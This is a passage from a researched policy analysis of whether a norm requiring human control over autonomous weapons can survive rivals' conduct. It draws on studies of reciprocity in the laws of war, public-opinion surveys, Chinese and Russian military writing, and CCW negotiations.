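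Defenders of reprisals answer that the threat does more good than the act. The British law professor G.I.A.D. Draper thought armies had obeyed the law more from fear of reprisals than because of the reprisals themselves. Moir replies that it's difficult to show that the threat prevented any violations, and that reprisals, once carried out, are much more likely to cause escalation than obedience. They could both be right, because if the threat usually works, the cases historians can study will mostly be the ones where it failed. Statistics on compliance can avoid some of this bias by including wars in which nobody retaliated.

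States can have reasons beyond goodwill to keep unconditional duties. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation*, Peeler distinguishes immediate exchange from what he calls diffuse reciprocity, in which states obey because compliance builds a reputation and supports rules they value in the long run. Diffuse reciprocity could sustain human control in minor wars and between states that expect to need each other's trust, though probably not in a war for survival.

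The case against reciprocity is much stronger when the enemy is a party that cheats than when it is a state that never joined. It may be impossible to establish whether a drone chose its own target, but anyone can look up whether a state has accepted a protocol. Article 7 of the CCW therefore gives a state some relief from a protocol when it faces an outsider, without giving either side much room to invent a violation. But the protocol might not apply in the wars that worry people most if Russia or the United States stayed out of it.

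Negotiators could allow a state to reply in kind to a member's cheating only after independent investigators had confirmed the violation. A partial precedent is the mechanism the United Nations set up in 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks. Zanders notes that the Gas Protocol provided its legal basis. Investigators would make false accusations harder, but they would need access to the drones and probably to the software, and the cheater could keep its advantage while they worked. With the numbers used earlier, restraint in the repeated game doesn't survive three extra periods of delay, so if a period is a month, a three-month investigation would be too slow.

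## Statistics and surveys on whether restraint depends on the enemy's restraint

Humanitarian law mostly requires armies to keep a rule even if the enemy breaks it, but armies may not behave that way. Political scientists have compared how both sides acted in the last century's wars. Their comparisons show what governments did under pressure, but cover only older rules. Pollsters have asked people whether they would still oppose autonomous weapons if a rival had them, though most of the people who answered weren't at war.

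### Two sides that behave alike

The political scientist James Morrow built the main dataset. It covers the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1899 to the Gulf War in 1991, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, the law professor Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book. Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan, and scored how well each side obeyed the laws of war on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners and civilians. He could then see whether a side that broke a rule tended to face an enemy that also broke it.

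Morrow (2007) reports in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that a state's restraint did depend on its enemy's restraint, and more strongly if both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Joint ratification made restraint more likely, but it also made violations by both sides more likely once restraint failed. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to obey it, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved.

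Morrow's draft chapters from 2009, *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, argue that legal obligations have little effect on their own. A treaty helps mainly by making clear what counts as a violation, so each side knows when to retaliate and what would provoke the other. On this view, a treaty requiring human control over weapons would have a fair chance of lasting if both the United States and China had ratified it, but if one of them broke it, the other would probably break it too. The results are less encouraging if the rival never joins.

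Compliance also varied a lot by issue. Morrow writes that states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, that limits on targeting civilians have generally failed, and that the rules on prisoners have worked in some cases and not in others. Compliance is worse on average for rules that individual soldiers have more chances to break on their own. A government can control its stocks of gas, but it can't supervise every soldier when an enemy tries to surrender. The enemy also can't easily tell whether a killing was policy or one soldier's decision, a problem Morrow calls noise.

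Where human control would fall on this scale depends partly on who can switch on a weapon's autonomy. If any drone crew can do it, the rule resembles the one on taking prisoners. If the defence ministry issues drones with autonomy locked and only headquarters can unlock it, the rule is closer to the one on gas. A lock would prevent violations that the government didn't want, though it wouldn't help the enemy see what the drones were doing.

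Morrow's book, *Order within Anarchy*, also finds that violations occur early in wars. Early violations strengthen the case for a reserve capability and leave little time to establish the facts. Iran accused Iraq of using gas within the first two months of their war in 1980, but outside experts did not document a case until March 1984. Both countries belonged to the Gas Protocol, and Morrow says that Iran eventually used gas as well, though much less than Iraq.

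### Treaties and the killing of civilians

By contrast, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states which had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states which hadn't. This was also true of democracies that had signed, and of wars in which both sides had joined the treaty. Neither the type of government nor ethnic or religious differences between the enemies explained the killing. The data did fit a theory based on what combatants expect to gain by killing civilians.

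This conflicts with Morrow's findings less than it seems to. Civilians are only one of his nine issues, and he also thinks the treaties have generally failed to protect them. The two studies also measure different things. Suppose that in 100 wars without a treaty, each side has a 50% chance of breaking a rule, whatever its enemy does. On average, both sides obey in 25 wars, both break the rule in 25, and only one breaks it in 50. Now suppose a treaty makes each side copy the other, so that both obey in 50 wars and both break the rule in 50. There are 100 violators either way, so a study that counts violations would find no effect from the treaty, while a study of reciprocity would find a very large one.

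That can't be the whole explanation, because Morrow reports both better compliance and more reciprocity when both sides have ratified the treaty. If both studies are right, most of the improvement must come from issues other than the deliberate killing of civilians.

Valentino and colleagues provide the best statistical support for the objection. States killed civilians when they thought it would help them win, and their treaty promises made no measurable difference. A treaty against letting machines choose targets might do no better if the practice brought a comparable advantage. But civilian deaths vary so much from war to war that the past treaties could have saved a fair number of people without the effect showing up in the statistics.

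### Why matching conduct may not be reciprocity

Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard these data are to interpret. Chilton cites figures from Morrow's book that about 4% of the soldiers whom Germany captured from Western powers died in its camps, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, more than three million people. The Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union hadn't, so the contrast fits Morrow's theory. But Nazi ideology also treated Soviet citizens as racially inferior, so we would expect much the same contrast even if no treaty had existed. Morrow considers cultural explanations for the treatment of prisoners and rejects them in favour of reciprocity, but the eastern front is a poor test between the two.

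Two armies can also behave alike because a war is long and bitter, without either reacting to the other. Their violations would still be correlated, which could be mistaken for reciprocity.

Some reciprocity comes from soldiers rather than governments. In the Pacific war, some Japanese soldiers raised white flags to lure Americans into the open and kill them, and American troops responded by ignoring white flags. A norm of human control could erode the same way, even if the official rule stayed in place. Operators who had lost friends to unsupervised drones might approve whatever target their own software suggested.

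The dataset covers few wars, and dividing them into pairs of opposing states makes it look larger than it is. A war between ten allies and three enemies can produce 30 pairs. Scoring both sides of each pair on nine issues gives up to 540 scores, many of which reflect decisions by the same few governments.

States also choose whether to ratify, and those that intend to obey a treaty have less reason to stay out, so ratification may predict good conduct without causing it. Morrow more or less accepts this, because he treats a democracy's ratification as a signal of its intentions. A treaty can still be useful as a signal, but Chilton points out that the signal weakens once almost every state has joined, as with the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their 196 parties. He adds that pressing reluctant governments to ratify would make ratification less informative. Supporters of a human control treaty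 would then have to choose between getting many states to join and keeping ratification a reliable sign that a state will comply.

### When a rival builds the weapon first

In peacetime, most people in most surveys oppose autonomous weapons. A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that about 55% of American adults opposed their use. Opposition was stronger among people in the armed forces, veterans and military families, and strongest among active-duty troops. Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch put opposition at about 61% across many countries.

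Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a version of Carpenter's question but varied what people were told about the weapons, including how effective they were and whether they protected troops. Opposition fell substantially when people were told that autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Horowitz has also said that people's moral qualms go away once they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Carpenter criticised his study in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Their dispute is partly about law, because the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". One can reasonably argue that someone who has just heard how many soldiers a weapon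 will save is no longer reporting only their conscience, but the objection that the norm cannot survive military competition is about what people will accept under that kind of pressure.

A Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 put the question about rivals directly. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, give the results:

| Should the United States develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | Support | Oppose |
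|---|---|---|
| No mention of other countries | 39% | 48% |
| If other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

Strong support for AI weapons roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%, when a rival built them first, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Majority opinion also switched from opposition to support. But if nobody became newly opposed, two-thirds of the original opponents (32 of the 48 percentage points) stayed opposed.

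The roughly 14% of respondents who changed their minds want restraint if rivals show it and weapons if rivals don't. Their preferences fit a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about rivals could keep them in favour of restraint. The 39% who favour building the weapons anyway would need some other reason to support restraint.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 preprint, tested the effect with an experiment in a survey of 2,500 Americans. People who learned that rivals or allies were already developing autonomous weapons became more supportive of them. The result for allies is more surprising, because an ally's weapons aren't a threat. Perhaps some people find a weapon more acceptable once other countries are building it, in which case the stigma could fade even among people who don't feel threatened.

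However, competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can consistently want a limit and also want the weapons until one exists. In a separate survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% of respondents wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to monitor it.

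These questions about rivals concern developing weapons, not using them, and Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) suggests that support for the two differs greatly. In the poll of 1,976 American adults, conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and only 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Yet 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them, a position close to support for a reserve capability.

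People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so both large majorities are probably somewhat inflated. Morning Consult also ran the poll on a single day in February 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. Still, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely (81%) to want a human to make the final decision, which is unusual for a question about military policy.

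None of these surveys asked people what they would want after an enemy had started killing their own soldiers with unsupervised drones. Research on older rules of war comes closer. Chu's *A Clash of Norms?* (2019), a study of American opinion on prisoners of war, describes two ways the law could shape people's views. They may come to reject the abuse of prisoners unconditionally, or they may see the law as a deal that entitles them to retaliate if the enemy breaks it. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war, and found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

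### Fewer mistakes, less disapproval

People's attitudes seem to depend even more on a weapon's accuracy than on what rivals are doing. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had 999 Americans read a story in June 2022 about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. In the story, a commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one to attack a suspected training camp in a village. The researchers randomly varied what they told people about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

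The table shows the percentage who preferred the autonomous drone. The 7% is the study's reported figure. The others come from applying its odds ratios (2.0, 10.2 and 1.2) one after another, and are rough because the regressions also adjust for factors such as age and education.

| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Prefer the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No information | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
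| Slightly higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

The last step isn't statistically significant, so a slight advantage in accuracy was enough to produce nearly all of the change. In a separate survey, 300 people read the story without any risk figures. On average, they guessed a 55% risk of misidentification for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Much of the disapproval therefore seems to come from beliefs about today's technology, and would fade as the software improved.

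Some public support for human control would remain even if autonomous weapons were safer for civilians. People who thought the two drones posed about equal risk to civilians still tended to prefer the remote-controlled one, and about a third of participants chose it even when it was much more dangerous to civilians. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity mattered. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) similarly found in two American election surveys that moral conviction was common, but that some people's views depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

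The Nigerian story is limited as a test of the norm because the remote-controlled drone always works. The commander gives up nothing by keeping a human in control except, in some versions, accuracy. A commander whose radio links are jammed may have to choose between an autonomous drone and no attack, and the 7% is weak evidence of what people would want then.

Rosendorf and Smetana have since extended the research to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China with two colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the Gallup result, because the experiment varied the enemy's identity but not its weapons. Chinese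 respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons than the others.

### From opinion to policy

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Finland, Taiwan and the United States (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. This is mildly good news for the norm, because the Chinese public ranks these uses much as Western publics do. But the Chinese government doesn't have to win elections. Morrow found that ratification predicts the conduct of democracies but not of other states, which suggests that domestic opinion restrains some governments much more than others.

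Fear seems to go with greater support for military AI. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. Across the whole survey, so were people who saw greater risks in AI, which Jungherr and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. These are correlations across all six uses of military AI in the survey, so they don't show that fear makes people accept weapons that choose their own targets. But they are consistent with the withdrawals from the mine ban, since the governments that left were those most afraid of a Russian invasion.

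Officers' opinions may matter more than voters' once a war has started. In 1940, British officers objected to gassing German troops even though the head of the army favored it. Carpenter's finding of strong opposition among American troops is therefore encouraging, but it dates from 2013, long before either army in Ukraine was launching thousands of small attack drones a month. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but did not ask whether they would keep a rule that the enemy had dropped.

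Surveying Ukrainians would be more useful than surveying Americans, because Russia has probably already used fully autonomous drones against Ukraine. Researchers could ask soldiers and civilians there whether they want to keep their defence ministry's rule against such drones, and whether they would still keep it if it meant losing more territory.

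## What Chinese and Russian sources say about keeping humans in control

Americans are more willing to build autonomous weapons when pollsters mention that a rival has already built some. Whether China and Russia will let machines choose targets is a separate question, and people who claim that these rivals will ignore a norm of human control have offered little evidence on it. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) quotes one such claim, from a US government commission on AI, that China may "not be constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the American military.

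Chinese military authors have written a lot about controlling AI, and most of them want people to stay in command. Russia's published plans contain little about who should choose targets, but its army has probably fielded a drone, the V2U, that chooses its own targets.

### Obedient machines and unreliable officers

Authoritarian rulers have to worry about their own officers as well as foreign armies. A ruler may promote officers for loyalty rather than skill, divide the forces into rival commands and insist on approving important decisions himself. Political scientists call these precautions coup-proofing.

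A ruler like this has some reason to distrust weapons he can't supervise. A drone that has lost contact with its operator could start a fight the ruler didn't want. A large autonomous force might also make a coup easier, because someone with the access codes to a drone swarm may need to persuade only a few technicians, rather than thousands of soldiers, to help him seize the capital.

The same fear can make machines attractive. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argues that a leader who could automate repression wouldn't need a large force of police or mercenaries, or have to buy its loyalty. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that autonomous weapons "will not disobey orders or succumb to humanitarian sentiment". Both arguments are mainly about soldiers who might refuse to commit atrocities. They are weaker for a war between armies, because few soldiers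 refuse to fire at enemy tanks.

According to GovAI's talk summary *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz analyses autonomous weapons in terms of their speed and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. Any army might want the speed, and a ruler who distrusts his officers may also welcome weapons that reduce their control without reducing his own.

But neither incentive is much evidence of whether a person or software would pick the target. A ruler who centralises decisions mainly wants to control when his forces fight and against whom. He could do that and still let drones choose among the trucks in a valley he has marked on a map. He might even prefer software written in the capital to the judgment of thousands of junior officers. And if he mostly wants obedience, he can get it from remotely controlled drones flown by a few trusted operators, which keeps a human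 in the loop.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system suggests that even a highly centralised state will delegate if it fears losing contact with its forces. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, in most accounts, the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Soviet leaders presumably disliked giving local commanders that power but thought being unable to retaliate would be worse.

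Horowitz thinks the type of government is one influence on how states will use AI with nuclear weapons, but that a state's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack matters most. Jamming could similarly make an autocrat delegate decisions about conventional weapons that he would rather keep.

### What Chinese military authors want

In a 2017 speech to the Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping told China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to speed up "intelligentization". CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* defines this broadly as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence. Researchers have since examined Chinese military authors' writing on the subject, much of it from PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the party commission that runs the armed forces.

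Pollpeter and Kerrigan, of the American research organisation CNA, reviewed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, 69% of them from PLA Daily. Most authors expected humans to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially in strategic decisions, but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. A minority expected machines to replace people completely, because war would become too fast and complicated for the human brain. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that some Chinese scholars call the point when this happens a "battlefield singularity".

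Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, surveyed all roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Of these, 132 discussed military AI, and Takagi found that their authors knew its weaknesses well. A language model predicts likely words from its training data, so it may give useless answers about situations that the data don't cover. Armies collect a lot of information through reconnaissance and intercepted messages, but nobody has labelled it for training, and the enemy has deliberately falsified some of it. Authors also worried that weapons could escape control and kill civilians indiscriminately, or strike first when nobody intended it.

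Some writers in the same newspaper nevertheless expect AI to take over command in three phases. It would first advise commanders, then draft entire operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning to combat. As evidence that AI could surpass most commanders, they cite its scores on the US bar exam and a biology olympiad. These exams are a poor test of command in battle because they don't include an opponent trying to deceive the test-taker.

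The reasons for keeping humans in command differ in how long they are likely to last. Some authors rely on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war, which better software won't refute. Others say that machines lack creativity or are easy to fool, and these authors could change their minds after a few successful trials.

### Commanding an operation and choosing a target

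Chinese authors can insist on human command and still accept autonomous weapons. At the start of 2025, PLA Daily ran an article warning against letting AI replace human judgment, which The Week covered in *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). But according to Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the article recommended that commanders plan and AI carry out the plan under human oversight. If the AI chooses targets while carrying out the plan, the human overseeing it is on the loop.

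The table sorts several Chinese proposals and predictions by the terms their authors use for weapons. The classifications are approximate because the authors seldom say who approves each attack.

| What Chinese authors propose or expect | Closest arrangement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control autonomous weapons at every step up to and including the attack | In the loop | Pollpeter and Kerrigan |
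| AI needs a human in the loop because it doesn't understand law or ethics | In the loop | Takagi |
| Commanders plan and AI executes under human oversight | On the loop | Millennium Post |
| Humans assign missions and targets, then weapons carry out reconnaissance and strikes alone | In the loop if the targets are specific enough, otherwise on or out of it | Pollpeter and Kerrigan |
| Unmanned systems detect targets and start attacks by themselves | Out of the loop | Pollpeter and Kerrigan |

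The first row is the clearest support for the norm, but it rests on one article that readers can't easily check, because Pollpeter and Kerrigan's footnote for it leads, evidently by mistake, to an essay about Chinese people living overseas. Another author in their collection wrote that total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". He wanted commanders to decide personally when to begin an operation and how to use autonomous systems, but accepted that the systems, once in use, might eventually not need human control.

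The largest study has the same limitation. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and concentrated on about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Using combinations of keywords, he found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander.

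Much of this increase reflects more coverage of AI. Articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share with the assurance about commanders rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. The number linking AI to command roughly tripled, growing almost as fast as the assurances. Still, the newspaper kept printing the assurance as its enthusiasm for AI increased. If the PLA were preparing its officers for machines to take over, one might expect the newspaper to have dropped it.

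Lim's count is evidence about command, but it doesn't show that the PLA wants a person to approve each target. He reports that PLA Daily's writers describe autonomy as a progression from human in the loop, to on the loop, to out of the loop. In their description, commanders delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene, which would allow a drone to choose which trucks to attack.

The PLA's more technical writing puts more emphasis on delegating to machines. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers. Two authors from an air defence brigade described software that would receive a live list of targets, match a weapon to each one, assign the strikes and end by "autonomously closing the kill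 chain", the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. The software would be choosing only the weapons if a person had put each target on the list, but it could be choosing the targets too if sensors fed the list directly.

In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones in tests by researchers at a PLA university. The reported missions included reconnaissance of several targets, which doesn't require an operator to approve attacks. But if 200 drones each found a target to attack and the operator took ten seconds to approve each one, the last drone would wait over half an hour. To attack with such a swarm, the PLA would need many more operators, approval of targets in groups, or drones that select targets without human approval.

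Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the PLA had yet put these ideas about faster kill chains and cooperating drones into practice. They also found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or escalation, whereas Takagi found quite a lot. Most of the difference probably comes from their sources, since someone writing a journal article about missile guidance has less reason to discuss accidental war than someone writing about military theory. Still, it's a little worrying that the people closest to building the weapons may write the least about losing control of them.

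### What the purges change

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its joint staff. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains. He made his career in party discipline and has never commanded troops in the field.

Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the investment in AI, which Xi hopes can make up for the commanders' weaknesses. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, whose work Lim discusses, studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and similarly suggest that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for what the three call a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. This is close to the argument that rulers prefer obedient machines, though it concerns software that advises commanders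 more than weapons that attack on their own.

Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI, and none of the 52 articles in the CNA survey proposed AI as a solution to officers' professional failings. The PLA discusses those failings openly, so tact alone doesn't explain the lack of such proposals. Its slogan "the five incapables" describes officers who can't, for example, judge a situation or make operational decisions on their own. According to CSBA, an American think tank, diagnoses of the PLA's weaknesses come mostly from political leaders rather than the military itself.

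Officers may therefore defend human command partly to defend their own position, as Lim acknowledges. This could help the norm, since people who would lose power to machines have a strong reason to resist them. But a general loses little power if software replaces the junior operator who approves each drone's target, so self-interest gives officers much less reason to defend human control of each attack than to defend human command.

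The purges could also make AI less reliable. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear may exaggerate how ready their units are, and software that advises commanders would then learn from false reports. Lim found that PLA Daily articles discuss bad training data and falsified reports separately, but never connect them to pressure from the purges. Such criticism of Xi would be hard to publish in his own commission's newspaper, so its absence doesn't show that officers have missed the problem.

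Targeting software learns mostly from cameras, radar and other sensors, and fear doesn't distort that data in the same way. So the purges may ruin the software that helps a general plan a campaign but hardly affect a drone's ability to recognise tanks. They give Xi a reason to distrust his planning software, but little reason to keep a person in control of each weapon.

### Russian plans and Russian drones

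Two Russian government documents on AI and drones, as Bondar describes them, set goals for industry and research but no rules on who may choose a target. President Putin's May 2024 decree on national development names unmanned systems, autonomous vehicles and AI as critical technologies. A draft strategy for unmanned aviation calls for producing about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, and prioritizes research on swarm control, autonomous navigation and computer vision.

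Russia keeps its ten-year armament programme secret, so it could contain an order for fully autonomous weapons. In June 2025 Putin called for a new version that would integrate AI on a large scale. That instruction can't have led to the V2U drones, because they had reportedly been in combat since at least May.

Bondar's account of Kronshtadt, a Russian company that depends on government contracts, also suggests that official plans weren't the main cause. In 2021 the company promoted software for swarms in which an operator would designate the targets and the drones would divide the work. One of its proposed aircraft, the Grom, would manage up to ten smaller drones. Kronshtadt was still developing the Grom in 2024, and Bondar found no evidence that the swarms had reached combat. By August 2025, industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. Volunteers and civilian engineers had more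 success with the cheap Molniya drone, which the state began to finance and mass-produce only after it had proved useful at the front.

Kronshtadt, a company close to the Russian state, advertised a system in which people would choose the targets, but the army then fielded a drone that probably chooses its own. Anyone relying on Kronshtadt's brochures would have underestimated how much targeting Russia was willing to delegate to machines.

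Bondar attributes Russia's move towards autonomy to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses of equipment. This convincingly explains terminal guidance and drone navigation without satellites. It doesn't fully explain why Russia let a machine choose targets, because Ukraine faced the same pressures and still had an official rule against fully autonomous operation in mid-2026. Russia's greater tolerance of civilian deaths may account for some of the difference, as may Ukraine's dependence on foreign governments that might object. Russia may also have had suitable software sooner.

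Civilian rules on AI wouldn't have restrained the army either. A draft policy from August 2025 promised a "human-centered approach" and a ban on harming people, but a draft law published in March 2026 exempts defence and security. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI that includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. Russia is thus concentrating decisions about AI at the top while its drones probably pick targets without contacting anyone, so coup-proofing evidently doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

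### How much published doctrine can predict

PLA Daily's assurances would be strong evidence if China were much less likely to publish them when it didn't intend to keep them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that China would keep human control of each attack in a major war. Suppose also that PLA Daily would publish these assurances with 90% probability if China meant to keep control, and with 70% probability if it didn't, since they reassure officers and foreigners either way. After reading them, the person should raise the 40% to only about 46%:

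$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 0.46$$

These numbers are invented, but official newspapers deserve roughly this kind of caution. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the position the PLA has authorised, not of what its officers privately believe. Detailed complaints about unreliable data are more informative than promises to keep humans in command, because the complaints make the PLA look weaker. Unreliable data gives the PLA a practical reason to delay delegating decisions to machines, though only until its engineers solve the problem.

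Procurement requests are harder to dismiss as propaganda because somebody has to spend money on them. Bresnick and colleagues found that the PLA was building prototypes for targeting, undersea tracking and decision support. But an army could buy much the same software whether it planned to have people approve targets, hold delegation to machines in reserve, or delegate from the first day of a war.

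Secrecy makes all of this harder to assess in China and Russia than in the United States, but published rules don't fully predict what democracies do either. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the United States and about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Jon Lindsay writes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that democracies and autocracies alike are trying to replace human fighters with autonomous systems. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukraine also tried drones that chose their own targets, though unlike Russia it apparently stopped using them. Democracy may therefore affect how widely an army uses such weapons more than whether it tries them.

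The objection also holds only if rivals will delegate whatever other states do, but some Chinese authors appear to think that their country is responding to the United States. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that once a "hegemonic country", presumably the United States, deploys autonomous weapons widely, it will find military intervention easier. They also feared an arms race. These warnings are convenient propaganda for China, but American officials express much the same fear about China. If both sides are sincere, their rivalry may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance could change what both of them build.

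## What limits rival states have accepted in negotiations

The limits that diplomats accept or refuse are better evidence of what a rival state wants to be free to do than its military authors' promises to keep people in command. Military authors give up nothing by making such promises, but a state's own forces may later have to obey a rule its diplomats negotiate. So far the major military powers have accepted a promise about nuclear weapons and a description of autonomous weapons, but no new binding limit on conventional weapons.

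### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The United States also made this promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that year, and Britain's defence ministry promised human political control of the country's nuclear weapons at all times. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

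The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the 2024 statement, software could still judge whether a missile warning is real and recommend a response to a president who has ten minutes to choose. The word "informing" in the 2022 promise covers at least some of that work. Neither commitment restricts conventional weapons, even an autonomous craft that hunts submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

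Nobody verifies promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and no nuclear power is likely to show a rival how it transmits launch orders. The promises may hold anyway, because leaders want to make this decision themselves and would gain little by handing it to a machine. In the repeated game, restraint doesn't depend on detection if the payoff for breaking the promise while the rival keeps it (T) is no greater than the payoff for mutual restraint (R). A state has more to gain from automation if it expects a surprise attack to kill everyone who could order retaliation, a fear that led the Soviet Union to build its Perimeter system. Russia joined neither the 2022 promise nor the 2024 statement.

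The promise between Washington and Beijing is only a political statement, and one of the two presidents who made it has left office. Congress wrote a similar principle into a defence act in December 2024, so the American commitment doesn't depend entirely on who is president. In November 2026, American diplomats said that Xi and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on The Guardian's coverage. That would extend the subject to conventional weapons, but the United States was still unwilling to accept a binding treaty.

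### China's five conditions

In April 2018, China's delegation to the CCW said that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. In working papers from 2018 and 2022, China gave five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, which the later paper called unacceptable:

- The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its mission.
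- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon apparently has to meet all five conditions to be banned, so almost everything would still be permitted. Russia's V2U would fall outside the ban. It can kill, and nobody can recall the versions without a modem, but people choose when and where to launch it, it looks for particular kinds of object, and nobody has reported that it learns in flight. An army could also avoid meeting the third condition by fitting a receiver for an abort signal, even if jamming would usually block the signal. The law already prohibits weapons that meet the fourth condition, because they are indiscriminate, and few commanders would want a weapon that meets the fifth.

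China's description of acceptable weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. A drone without a radio doesn't meet that description, so the V2U is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. If China applied the stricter description to its own forces, it would come fairly close to keeping a human on the loop. But a government could claim that it controls a drone by choosing the area the drone searches, much as some PLA authors want commanders to control an operation without choosing each target.

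### What the expert group agreed

The CCW's group of governmental experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted by consensus, on 4 September 2026, a set of elements for a possible agreement. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel welcomed the result a week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States have not yet decided whether the elements will become binding, or in what form.

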